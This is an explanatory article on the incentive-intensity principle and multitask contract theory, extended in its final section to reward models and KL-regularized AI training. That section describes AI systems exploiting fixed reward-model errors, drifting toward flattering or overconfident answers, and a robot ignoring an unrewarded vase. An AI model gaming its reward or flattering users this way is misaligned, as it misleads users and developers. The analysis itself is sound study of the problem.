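# The incentive-intensity principle and how hard to optimize an imperfect measure

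## How strong an incentive should be when performance is measured with noise

The incentive-intensity principle is a result in the economics of contracts about how steeply a reward should rise with a measure of performance. It applies when one party, called the principal, wants another, called the agent, to do work that the principal cannot observe directly. The principal might be a shop owner and the agent a salesperson, or the principal might be a company's shareholders and the agent its chief executive. The principal can usually see some result of the work, such as monthly sales, and can tie pay to it. According to the principle, how strongly pay should depend on that result is a matter of how much extra effort is worth, how precisely the result reflects effort, how well the agent tolerates risk, and how much the agent's effort responds to reward.

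Developers of AI systems face a similar choice. They train a system to score well on something they can compute, which is seldom exactly what they want from it, and they have to decide how hard to optimize that score. In both cases the measure is a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone rewards or optimizes in place of what they really want. (Economists say "performance measure".) Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target.

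A proxy can be imperfect because of noise or distortion. Noise is random error that the agent's choices do not affect. For example, a rainy month lowers a shop's sales however hard the salesperson works. Distortion is a mismatch between what raises the proxy and what raises true value, as when the salesperson increases this month's sales by pressuring customers into purchases they will regret. The basic formula behind the principle accounts only for noise.

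### Where the principle comes from

In *Moral hazard and observability*, Bengt Holmström (1979) studied an agent who privately chooses an action that, together with chance, determines a payoff. If the principal could see the action, she could pay a fixed wage for the right one and penalize any other, and the agent would bear no avoidable risk. When she sees only the payoff, any pay that rewards effort also rewards luck. Holmström concluded that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off.

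This became known as the informativeness principle. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) stated that an extra signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about what the agent did that the existing measure does not. He illustrated this with burglary insurance. Suppose a householder's precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the burglar takes. The policy should then include a deductible, to reward precaution, and cover all losses above it, because the size of the loss adds no information about the precautions.

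The principle also explains why it can make sense to pay people partly on things they do not control. A car salesperson does not control other dealers' sales, but those sales help the employer judge whether high sales reflect a good salesperson or a good market. *Incentive Pay* (MacKie-Mason, 2008) gives the weight for such an indicator. If the measure is effort plus noise ε, and y is an outside indicator, the principal should pay on the measure plus γy, with γ = −cov(ε, y)/var(y). When the whole market rises, this adjustment lowers the salesperson's score. If the correlation between ε and y is 0.8, the adjustment removes 64% of the noise variance.

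That leaves the shape of the pay schedule, on which the early models gave some strange answers. James Mirrlees studied the natural case in which output equals effort plus normally distributed noise. He found that the principal can come as close as she likes to the ideal outcome by paying a flat wage and imposing a severe penalty for extremely low output. Such low output is overwhelming evidence of slacking, so a diligent agent almost never suffers the penalty. Hardly any employer pays this way. Holmström traces the strange result to an imbalance in the model, where the agent makes a single choice but the principal can fine-tune pay at every possible outcome.

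In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987) model an agent who chooses effort repeatedly while watching the results accumulate, and who can therefore exploit elaborate pay schedules. For example, a salesperson with a bonus for reaching a monthly target will hold back sales for next month if, by the 28th, the target is out of reach or already passed. Under linear pay, the next sale is worth the same at every point, so the salesperson gains nothing by shifting it. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best pay is linear in the running totals for an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (one whose dislike of a given gamble does not change with wealth). In the continuous-time version, the solution is the same as if the agent chose the mean of a normal distribution once and the principal had to use linear pay. This result justifies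 the simple algebra below, although the proof depends on the assumption about risk attitudes.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts then stated the result in words for management students in their textbook *Economics, Organization and Management* (1992). As MacKie-Mason summarizes the book, the four factors are the additional profit from more effort, how precisely the principal can estimate effort, the agent's risk tolerance, and the agent's responsiveness to incentives.

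### The derivation

The agent exerts effort e. The principal sees only e + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and variance σ². Pay is linear:

pay = a + b(e + ε)

Here a is the base salary and b is the incentive intensity, which is how much pay rises when the measure rises by one unit. Effort costs the agent c(e) in money terms, and each additional unit of effort costs more than the one before.

Expected pay is a + be, and the variance of pay is b²σ². An agent with constant absolute risk aversion r values a normally distributed payment at its mean minus half of r times its variance. The agent's position is therefore worth

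a + be − c(e) − ½rb²σ²

The last term is the price of risk. It grows with the square of b, so doubling the incentive quadruples it.

The agent picks e to make this expression as large as possible, which means working until the cost of one more unit equals the reward for it:

c′(e) = b

Neither the salary nor the noise appears in this condition.

The principal is neutral towards risk, and a unit of effort is worth p to her. Her expected gain is pe − a − be. Adding the two positions together cancels every payment between the parties and leaves the total surplus:

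S = pe − c(e) − ½rb²σ²

The principal can adjust a until the agent is just willing to take the job. She keeps whatever surplus remains, so it pays her to choose the b that makes S largest. Raising b by a small amount raises effort by 1/c″(e), which follows from differentiating the agent's condition. Each of those units of effort adds p − c′(e), or p − b, to the surplus, while the cost of risk rises by rbσ². At the best b the gain and the cost are equal:

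(p − b)/c″ = rbσ²

Solving for b gives the formula:

b* = p/(1 + rσ²c″)

Holmström derives the same expression for p = 1.

The incentive b should be no higher than p, the value of a unit of effort. An agent who receives p for each unit bears the full consequences of working harder, and the terms in the denominator reduce b below that level. Risk aversion and noise enter only as the product rσ², so an agent half as risk-averse facing twice the noise variance should get the same b. The last term, c″, measures how quickly effort becomes harder to supply. Raising b by one unit increases effort by 1/c″, so the incentive should be stronger when c″ is small. When c″ is large, effort barely responds and a strong incentive mostly rewards luck.

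### A worked example, with and without risk aversion

Let p = 1, c(e) = e²/2 and rσ² = 1. The agent's condition becomes e = b, and the surplus is b − b²/2 − b²/2, or b − b².

| Incentive b | Value of effort | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
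| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The surplus peaks at b = ½. At b = 1, the agent works as hard as would be ideal without noise, but the cost of the risk cancels the entire gain, so the pair would do equally well with a flat salary and no effort. Small errors near the peak matter little, since setting b at 0.4 or 0.6 loses only 4% of the available surplus.

The second column of the table rises with every row, so stronger incentives keep producing more of what the principal wants. On average, the measure also tracks effort just as well at b = 1 as at b = 0.25. The loss from too strong an incentive therefore comes entirely from the agent's dislike of an uncertain income, not from Goodhart's law.

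In this model, noise weakens the best incentive only through risk aversion. If the agent is risk-neutral (r = 0), the formula reduces to b* = p, which is 1 in the example, and σ² drops out. The best incentive would still be 1 if the noise were a hundred times larger, because one more unit of effort raises expected pay by b regardless of luck. The surplus becomes b − b²/2, which is highest at b = 1. Holmström describes the corresponding contract as renting the technology to the agent, who pays the principal a fixed sum and keeps whatever the work brings in.

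### Measuring more carefully where incentives are strong

So far σ² has been fixed, but a principal can often buy a better measure by auditing or by sampling more often. The monitoring-intensity principle, also from Milgrom and Roberts, is that she should spend more on measurement where incentives are stronger. Cutting σ² by one unit lowers the risk term by ½rb², so the same cut is worth four times as much at b = 1 as at b = ½. An employer who pays flat salaries gains nothing from a better measure, at least as far as pay is concerned.

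A smaller σ² also raises b*. Suppose a new measurement system halves rσ² in the example, from 1 to ½. With b left at ½, the surplus rises from 0.25 to about 0.31. Raising b to its new best value of ⅔ brings the surplus to 0.33. A principal who fixes the incentive before choosing a measure will therefore undervalue the better measure, and should make the two decisions together. The economist Gürtler, who builds a model on this complementarity, cites a finding that 13 of 15 firms using balanced scorecards (sets of performance indicators) tied employees' wages to the results. The finding is consistent with complementarity, but it lacks a comparison group of firms that measure less.

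### Do people respond, and do contracts follow the formula?

Responsiveness has the best evidence. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (2000) used records from the Safelite Glass Corporation, an American company that fits car windshields, from when it moved its workers from fixed pay to piece rates. Output per worker rose by 44%. Profits rose too, so Lazear concluded that the old system had been suboptimal, which in the formula means that b had been too low. About half of the 44% came from a change in who worked there, since piece rates attract and keep fast workers, so the figure overstates how much harder any given person worked. Windshields are also unusually easy to count, so the result is weak evidence about jobs where output is hard to measure.

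In *The Provision of Incentives in Firms*, Prendergast (1999) surveyed the wider literature and found considerable evidence that individuals respond to pay for performance, but less evidence that employers design contracts as the theory predicts.

The principle's weak point is its prediction that, other things equal, greater risk (a larger σ²) goes with weaker incentives (a smaller b). Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, collected the tests of this prediction by occupation and counted a relationship only if it was statistically significant at the 5% level.

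| Setting | What stands for incentive strength | Negative link, as predicted | Positive link | No significant link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Mostly the share of the firm they hold | 3 studies | 3 | 5 |
| Sharecroppers | Share of the crop they keep | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Franchising | Whether a chain franchises an outlet or runs it itself | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Franchisees' income depends largely on their outlet's results, while managers of company-owned stores have much weaker performance pay, so a chain that franchises more in risky settings does the opposite of what the formula implies. Another group of studies, on salespeople, subcontractors and others, showed no systematic pattern. Counting significant results is a crude way to combine studies, because it ignores their size and quality. Even so, none of the three occupations showed a clear negative link between risk and incentives, which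 leaves the model's central prediction with little support.

Prendergast's explanation is that uncertainty leads companies to delegate decisions, and delegation leads them to pay for results. His example is a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so headquarters makes most of the decisions there, watches whether the manager carries them out, and pays him a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia it has little idea what the manager should be doing, so it leaves the decisions to him and ties his pay to the project's profits, its only check on him.

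His model leaves out risk aversion altogether, to isolate this effect. In the simplest version there are two possible tasks, and their payoffs, apart from effort, are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The agent knows both draws and the principal knows neither. The agent also gets a small private benefit B from one of the tasks, and the principal cannot tell which. If she monitors effort, he works properly but at the task he enjoys, whose payoff averages zero. If she pays for output, he picks the better task, and the better of two such draws averages s/√π, or about 0.56s. Measuring output costs more than monitoring effort, by some amount m. Paying for output is the better choice when

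s/√π > m + B/2

The left side grows with uncertainty and the right side does not, so output-based pay appears once the setting is uncertain enough.

Uncertainty in this inequality is about which task is worth doing, whereas σ² in the original formula is error in the measure. Both effects can operate at once. Prendergast accepts that risk costs matter but argues that delegation can outweigh them. Researchers rarely observe how much discretion an employee has, so a study that compares pay with the volatility of the environment measures the combined effect. The explanation requires good measures of output. If an Armenian manager can doctor the accounts more easily than a Canadian one, the negative link between uncertainty and incentives can return. That would fit the contrast between sharecroppers, whose harvest can be weighed, and executives. But Prendergast built the theory knowing these results,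 so they support it only weakly.

Risk and incentives can also rise together while the formula holds. Gürtler points out that a rise in risk may prompt the principal to invest in better measurement, which then supports a stronger incentive. In the running example, suppose a system that lowers rσ² to ½ costs 0.1. At rσ² = 1, it would add only 0.083 to the surplus before its cost, so the principal doesn't buy it and sets b at 0.5. If the environment worsens and rσ² rises to 1.5, the same system adds 0.133, so she buys it and raises b to ⅔. An outsider who records only the environment sees more risk and a stronger incentive, although b* still falls with the noise that remains in the measure. Self-selection could mislead in a similar way if people who tolerate risk well end up in risky work. Prendergast notes that when Ackerberg and Botticini accounted for how farmers and contracts are matched,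 wealthier farmers were more likely to rent their land outright. This fits the risk-sharing account, since wealthier farmers can presumably bear more risk.

A laboratory experiment avoids most of these problems because the experimenter sets the noise and holds the job fixed. Corgnet and Hernán-González reported such a test, set in a simulated workplace, in *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives* (2019). When the relationship between effort and output became noisier, principals raised fixed pay and lowered performance pay, as the formula predicts. But agents produced substantially more in the noisy condition than in the baseline, despite the weaker incentives. In the derivation, effort depends only on b, through c′(e) = b, so a lower b should have reduced effort. The experiment therefore supports the formula's prediction about contracts but casts doubt on the model of effort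 behind it.

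## Why strong incentives backfire when the measure leaves something out

Under the noise formula, a flat salary is best only in the limit, as the noise in the measure or the agent's risk aversion grows without bound. Yet most employees receive fixed pay, including many whose output an employer could measure quite well. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, offered an explanation that requires neither noise nor risk aversion. Most jobs consist of several tasks, and rewarding one can draw the employee's attention away from the others.

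One of their illustrations is the dispute over paying teachers according to test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills the tests cover. A model with a single task can't represent that shift in effort.

### Two tasks that compete for time

Suppose a salesperson puts effort e1 into selling and e2 into the firm's reputation, for example by giving customers honest advice. His employer can count sales exactly but cannot measure reputation at all. A unit of effort is worth p1 to the employer in selling and p2 in reputation work. If the two tasks were independent, she should pay him the full value of his selling, b = p1, because the count contains no noise.

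Now suppose that each extra unit of selling displaces k units of reputation work, because the salesperson is busier. The solution that Holmstrom and Milgrom derive then becomes

b* = p1 − kp2

The employer should deduct the value of the displaced work from the commission. With p1 = p2 = 1 and k = ½, the best commission is half the value of the selling. (In their notation, k is C12/C22, where C12 is how much a unit of selling raises the marginal cost of reputation work and C22 is how fast that cost rises with reputation work itself.) Noise in the sales figures would lower the commission further, much as before.

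The sign of k matters a great deal in the dispute about tying teachers' pay to test scores. If drilling basic skills leaves less time and energy for teaching pupils to think, k is positive and pay should depend only weakly on scores. But if a class that has mastered the basics is easier to teach to think, k is negative, and the best incentive is stronger than the value of the basic skills alone would justify.

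When k is positive, setting the commission at least slightly below p1 always makes the salesperson and employer better off together. At b = p1, the salesperson's effort cost for the last unit of selling equals what that unit brings the employer, so the pair loses almost nothing by giving it up and gains valuable reputation work in its place. This assumes that he does some reputation work unrewarded. Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose that people enjoy working up to a point and need incentives only beyond it. If he did no unrewarded work, he would do no reputation work at any commission, and lowering the commission would not help.

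### Equal compensation and the fixed wage

In the extreme case, the agent divides his hours between two tasks and finds an hour of either equally hard. He will then put every hour into whichever task pays best, so a principal who wants both done has to make the reward for an extra hour equal across them. This is the equal-compensation principle, which course notes from the University of Michigan list alongside the incentive-intensity principle. If the principal cannot measure one of the tasks, its reward is zero, so the reward for the other must be zero too.

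Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of this for a contractor who remodels a home. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and without these the job is worth nothing to her. Under a flat fee, the contractor is content to work a certain number of hours and does not mind how he divides them, so he follows the homeowner's wishes. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads him to put all his hours into speed, which makes the job worthless. The flat fee is therefore best even if he is risk-neutral.

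The best incentive falls all the way to zero only because the hours are perfectly interchangeable. When tasks compete less directly, it falls but need not reach zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that clauses on timely completion are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality, and uncommon in home remodelling. That fits their account, though they acknowledge that such clauses may also be uncommon in remodelling because homeowners often change the design midway, which would nullify a deadline anyway.

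### A measure that points in the wrong direction

A measure can also reward activities that have no value. The economist George Baker analysed this problem in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) and *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002). In the 1992 paper, the agent learns something about his circumstances before acting, and a faulty measure leads him to work hard in the wrong circumstances. This is mathematically equivalent to a version in which he works hard at the wrong tasks, and that version is easier to follow.

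Let e = (e1, e2) be the agent's efforts on two tasks. True value is p·e = p1e1 + p2e2, and the proxy is g·e = g1e1 + g2e2. Effort costs the agent ½|e|², or ½(e1² + e2²), so here the tasks do not compete for time. The agent is risk-neutral and chooses e to maximize b(g·e) − ½|e|², which gives

e = bg

The incentive b determines how hard he works, but the proxy alone determines how he divides his effort. The surplus is

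S = p·e − ½|e|² = b(p·g) − ½b²|g|²

and it is highest at

b* = p·g/|g|² = (|p|/|g|) cos θ

where θ is the angle between p and g. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, separates this expression into scale and alignment. The ratio |p|/|g| corrects for units: if each unit of effort raises the proxy by a large amount, a small b is enough. The cosine is 1 when the proxy rewards the tasks in proportion to their value and falls to 0 when the two vectors are at right angles, in which case paying for the proxy achieves nothing.

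The ideal effort is e = p, and the surplus falls short of its ideal level by half the squared distance between e and p. By changing b, the principal can move the agent only along the line through g, so she does best to stop him at the point on that line closest to p. Beyond that point, extra effort takes him further from the ideal.

If the agent is risk-averse and the proxy contains noise, the cost of risk, ½rb²σ², comes off the surplus as before, and the formula becomes

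b* = p·g/(|g|² + rσ²)

Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the resulting surplus is the ideal surplus multiplied by cos²θ, for distortion, and by |g|²/(|g|² + rσ²), for noise. Even without noise, a proxy at 30 degrees to true value therefore preserves only 75% of the ideal surplus, and one at 60 degrees preserves 25%.

### The two-activity example

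Suppose that only the first activity has value but the proxy counts both equally. True value is e1 and the proxy is e1 + e2. Holmström interprets the second activity as manipulation of the measure. The agent sets e1 = e2 = b, so the value of his work is b. His honest effort costs b²/2 and his manipulation costs another b²/2, which leaves

S = b − b²

This is the same curve as in the noise example, so the best incentive is again ½. The second b²/2 was the cost of risk in that example, and here it is the cost of worthless work, which the principal must compensate the agent for to get him to take the job. At b = 1 the agent does the ideal amount of honest work, but the cost of his manipulation cancels the entire gain from that work.

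Risk neutrality removed the first problem, but it doesn't remove this one. The agent here is already risk-neutral, and the best incentive is still ½. The principal could also solve the first problem by renting the business to the agent, but that works here only if he can collect the true value of his work. If he receives only the proxy, the distortion remains. With both problems present (rσ² = 1), the best incentive is ⅓ and the surplus is about 0.17.

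A proxy closer to true value does help. The table compares several proxies for a risk-neutral agent.

| True value | Proxy | Best incentive | Surplus | Ideal surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | e1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| e1 | e1 + ½e2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| e1 | e1 + e2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| e1 + e2 | e1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

An audit that halves the payoff to manipulation corresponds to the second row. The audit raises the surplus from 0.25 to 0.4 and justifies a stronger incentive.

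In the last row, the proxy omits a valuable activity and half of the ideal surplus is lost, but the best incentive is still 1. When tasks do not compete, weakening the reward for the measured task does not increase effort on the omitted one. Incentives should be weaker because of an omission only when the measured task displaces the omitted one, as it did for the salesperson.

How much damage a distortion does also depends on how the tasks interact. Budde takes the same value e1 and proxy e1 + e2, but supposes that doing more of one task makes the other easier. The ideal now includes some of the second task, because it helps with the first. The proxy preserves ¾ of the ideal surplus, rather than the half one would expect from the angle between p and g, which is still 45 degrees.

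A proxy can correlate closely with true value and still be a poor basis for incentives. Gibbons, drawing on Baker's work, gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and its company's stock price, which may move together because the business cycle affects both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager whose bonus depends on them has reason to neglect the long run. Because the correlation comes from shared noise, it is little help in predicting what the manager will do once the bonus is in place.

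### Wells Fargo and the Atlanta schools

Holmström's Nobel lecture describes two such scandals, one of them at Wells Fargo, an American bank. The bank gave its branch managers strong incentives to sell additional products to existing customers and measured their performance daily. As it tightened its sales goals, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts earned the bank only about $2.6 million and cost customers an estimated $2.50 each. By the time of the lecture in December 2016, thousands of employees and the chief executive had lost their jobs or resigned, and the bank had incurred $185 million in penalties. Holmström considered the damage to the bank's reputation far worse.

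The other case followed the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which introduced test-based incentives into American schools. In Atlanta, investigators noticed extraordinary gains and losses in scores within one year. They found cheating on the 2009 tests at 44 of 56 schools and concluded that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. In 2015, courts convicted 11 teachers of racketeering.

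Holmström treats the fake accounts as the second activity in the example and says they should carry a large negative weight because they harm the bank's reputation. If each unit of manipulation does damage h, the surplus becomes (1 − h)b − b² and the best incentive falls to (1 − h)/2. Once h reaches 1, the principal should not reward the measure at all. In this linear model, the value of the work before the agent's costs either always rises with b or always falls. For value to rise at first and then fall, the model needs something more, such as manipulation that becomes relatively easier as the incentive strengthens.

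The two scandals show that people under pressure will manipulate a measure on a large scale, and that the harm can far exceed what the manipulation earns. They are weak evidence about how strong the incentives should have been, because Holmström chose them for having gone wrong and neither includes a comparison with similar branches or schools under weaker incentives. Wells Fargo's managers also faced sales goals, which encourage their own kind of gaming, as in the example of the salesperson with a monthly target.

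Strong incentives have sometimes succeeded. Holmström cites Safelite, the windshield company, and Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment. Both used aggressive piece rates but changed other parts of the organization to match. At Lincoln Electric, according to Gibbons, about half of a worker's pay is a bonus that depends on the supervisor's judgement of qualities such as cooperation and dependability.

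Withdrawing a bonus may not remove the incentive. Baker's model can explain why a school system might test pupils but not pay teachers for the scores, since paying them would encourage teaching to the test. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, reply that good scores may still bring a teacher a higher salary or a better class later. The effective b is then above zero even though it isn't written into any contract.

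### What firms use instead of strong pay

An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by making the alternatives less attractive. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the second approach to personal business during working hours. They assume that banning an activity, such as private phone calls, is easier for the employer than limiting it. The employee continues any activity she allows until another hour of it is worth no more to him than the commission he would earn by working.

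Suppose an hour of work is worth 1 to the employer, and t hours of a private activity are worth √t to the agent. At a commission of b = 0.8, he spends about 0.4 hours on the activity and gets a benefit of about 0.6. That is more than the time would have produced at work, so the employer should allow the activity and can pay him less. At b = 0.25, he spends 4 hours on it for a benefit of 2, but the time would have produced 4 at work, so she should ban it. She gains from allowing the activity only when b is above ½. Employers should therefore set stricter rules when incentives are weak and allow more freedom when they are strong. On this view, much of bureaucracy is a sensible response to poor measurement, although it also discourages initiative.

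Studies by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found that electronics companies were more likely to use employed salespeople, rather than independent sales representatives, where individual performance was hard to evaluate. The employees received fixed wages and could not sell other manufacturers' products, while the representatives worked entirely on commission and could. Holmström and Milgrom knew of these findings when they developed their explanation, so the findings support it less strongly than a successful prediction would.

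Ownership changes the balance in a similar way, which helps explain the franchising results that contradicted the noise formula. A franchisee benefits from the long-run value of the outlet, so he also needs a strong reward for current sales, or he would put too much effort into looking after the business and too little into selling. In the fast-food chains that Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss, franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties. Managers of company-owned outlets, who had no such stake, typically received no explicit performance pay.

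An employer can also divide tasks among workers by how easy they are to measure. Holmström and Milgrom show that, with two identical workers and many small tasks, the employer should give one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the hardest. The first can then have strong incentives without neglecting anything important, while the second has weaker incentives and a lighter workload. Holmström mentions a proposal by the economist Derek Neal to apply this to schools, where some teachers would specialize in social and other soft skills and not be responsible for narrow test results.

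The model assumes that the employer can separate tasks freely, which is often false. A worker can always produce faster by taking less care, and the employer can't assign the speed to one person and the care to another. Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that two workers should never share responsibility for a task, because both would then bear its risk. Corts (2007) finds that teams with group-based pay can still be the best design when the conflict between tasks is severe, because sharing tasks gives the employer more measures on which to base each worker's pay.

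## Which parts of the principle carry over to AI training

A developer who wants a language model to give better answers starts from a base policy, which is how the system behaves before any optimization against a proxy. People compare pairs of its answers, and the developer uses their choices to build a reward model, a learned function that gives any answer a score. Training then pushes the system towards answers that score well. The developer is the principal, the system is the agent and the score is the proxy. The terms of the contract have these counterparts, some much looser than others:

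| Term in the contract | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|
| p, value of a unit of effort | What a change in behaviour is really worth to the developer |
| b, incentive intensity | A multiplier on the score |
| c(e), cost of effort | None, unless the developer penalizes departure from the base policy |
| 1/c″, responsiveness | How much scores vary among the system's own answers |
| σ², noise | Error that is random afresh each time an answer gets a score |
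| r, risk aversion | Zero, since ordinary training maximizes the expected score |
| a, base salary | A constant added to every score, which has no effect |

### Multiplying the reward

A higher commission makes the salesperson work harder because his reward rises and his cost of effort does not. A system that only seeks the highest score has no such cost. Multiply every score by 100 and the best answer is still the best answer. (Larger rewards can make each training step bigger, but they don't change where a pure maximizer ends up.)

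The multiplier starts to matter once the developer penalizes departure from the base policy. The usual measure of departure is the KL divergence. If π₀ is the base policy and π the new one, KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log(π/π₀) over the answers that the new policy gives. A system that now always gives an answer it used to give half the time has moved by log 2, or about 0.69. The developer then maximizes

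E[bR] − KL(π‖π₀)

where R is the score. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, solves this using only the fact that KL divergence is never negative. Define a policy π_b = π₀e^(bR)/Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives bR = log Z + log(π_b/π₀), and substituting this into the objective turns it into

log Z − KL(π‖π_b)

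The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = π_b. The best policy is therefore π_b, which is the base policy with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(bR) and then rescaled.

Suppose the base policy gives two answers equally often, and one scores a point more than the other. The system gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time at b = 1, 88% at b = 2, and more than 99% at b = 5. Developers usually put a coefficient β on the penalty instead of multiplying the score by b. Dividing the objective by b shows that β = 1/b, so strengthening the incentive is the same as weakening the penalty.

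### Baker's formula without an employee

With this penalty, the mathematics of training can match Baker's model of a distorted measure exactly. As a hypothetical example, suppose two numbers describe an answer, a₁ for its accuracy and a₂ for how much it flatters the user. Under the base policy, they are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is g·a and the true value is p·a.

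Multiplying the base policy by e^(b g·a) moves the average answer from 0 to bg and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL divergence from the base policy is ½b²|g|². Baker's agent chose effort bg at a cost of ½b²|g|², so the average answer has taken the place of effort and the divergence has taken the place of its cost. If each unit of divergence counts as a real loss of one unit of value, the net gain is

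b(p·g) − ½b²|g|²

which is largest at b* = p·g/|g|², Baker's formula. When only accuracy has value but the proxy counts accuracy and flattery equally, b* is ½, as it was for the employee who could manipulate his results.

A lemma in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) states that, when the penalty counts as part of the goal, the loss from optimizing a wrong reward is β times the divergence between the resulting policy and the ideal one. In the Gaussian example with β = 1, that loss is ½|bg − p|², half the squared distance from the ideal, which is also the shortfall for Baker's agent.

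All of this depends on treating the divergence as a real harm. An employer has to compensate an employee for his effort, but nobody is harmed when a probability distribution changes. Without that penalty, the true value in the example is b(p·g), which is linear in b and keeps rising with no turning point. At b = 10 the answers are full of flattery, but they are also ten times as accurate as at b = 1, and nothing in the example makes flattery harmful.

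A developer may still have reason to count divergence from the base policy as a loss, because moving far from that policy may damage qualities the proxy ignores, such as fluent prose and variety. If each unit of divergence destroys κ units of value, the best incentive becomes p·g/(κ|g|²), so halving the estimate of κ doubles the incentive. The formula therefore needs an accurate estimate of κ, which is much harder to observe than an employee's wage demands.

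### Random errors and fixed errors

The noise term hardly carries over. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses an action and sees its reward plus a random error each time. The best policy under the KL penalty depends only on each action's average reward, because the errors average out. Noise slows learning, since four times the error variance means the learner needs about four times as many observations to estimate an average equally well, but it is no reason to aim for a weaker incentive. This is the risk-neutral case of the original formula, in which σ² drops out.

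A reward model's own mistakes behave differently, because a fixed error acts as distortion. Suppose the model always scores confident answers one point too high. Scoring the same answer a thousand times will not remove the extra point, and training increases the share of answers that receive it. If a confident and a cautious answer are equally good and equally common at first, the confident one takes over, as the higher-scoring answer did above.

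Random errors can also become fixed. A tired rater may make a mistake at random, but a reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons learns some of these mistakes and then gives the same answer the same wrong score every time. The amount of disagreement among raters is therefore a poor guide to how hard to optimize. That depends on the error left in the trained reward model and whether the system can find answers that exploit it.

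Correcting a fixed error is worth more when optimization is stronger. In the Gaussian example, halving the weight on flattery adds 0.375b² to the net gain, which is about 0.09 at b = ½ and 0.375 at b = 1. The monitoring-intensity principle carries over in this form, with the money spent on finding systematic faults in the reward model.

Fixed errors don't necessarily make optimization harmful, though. Suppose a developer generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score U = V + ε, where the true value V and the error ε are independent and normal with mean zero. Then

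E[V | U = u] = u·σV²/(σV² + σε²)

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. If the error variance is three times the variance in true value, the expected value is 1. The highest scores are partly luck, so the winner is on average worse than its score suggests. Researchers call this the regressional form of Goodhart's law. With both variances equal to 1, keeping the best of n answers gives these averages:

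| Answers generated | Score of the winner | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

As optimization gets harder, the gap between score and true value widens, but true value keeps rising. The developer should therefore still pick the highest-scoring answer, but expect its true value to be lower than its score. This advice holds under a normal distribution but can fail when extreme errors are much more common than extreme values.

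### Qualities that nobody measures

The multitask model carries over to AI training better than the noise model because it doesn't depend on noise or risk aversion. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) made an early case for applying it. The paper argued that developers can't write a complete reward function, just as lawyers can't write a complete contract. In its example, the developer of a self-driving car can easily reward a fast arrival but can only crudely reward making room for other drivers. A full reward for speed might outweigh the cruder reward, so the developer may do better to reward speed less than she could, or to leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward function altogether.

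Under the KL penalty, the best incentive follows the commission formula from the multitask model. Suppose the reward model in the Gaussian example now scores only thoroughness, and each extra unit of thoroughness in the base policy's answers goes with k fewer units of clarity. Optimizing for thoroughness then changes average thoroughness by b and average clarity by −kb. If a unit of thoroughness is worth p₁ and a unit of clarity is worth p₂, and the divergence is subtracted from this value as before, the best incentive is p₁ − kp₂. In the salesperson example, k measured how much reputation work an extra sale displaced, but here it measures a correlation in the base policy's answers, which the developer can check before training. If clear answers also tend to be thorough, k is negative and optimizing for thoroughness improves both.

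A lower commission helped the employer only because the salesperson did some reputation work without being rewarded for it. In training, unrewarded good behaviour has to come from the base policy. Optimizing less keeps the system closer to that policy, which helps only if the policy was already acceptable in the respects that nobody measures. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's comparison of a robot and a human worker shows why this matters. Both are rewarded for carrying boxes across a room, and the reward doesn't account for a vase that later appears in the way. The human walks around it because law, custom and the fear of a bad reputation fill the gaps in her contract, while the robot has only its reward to guide it.

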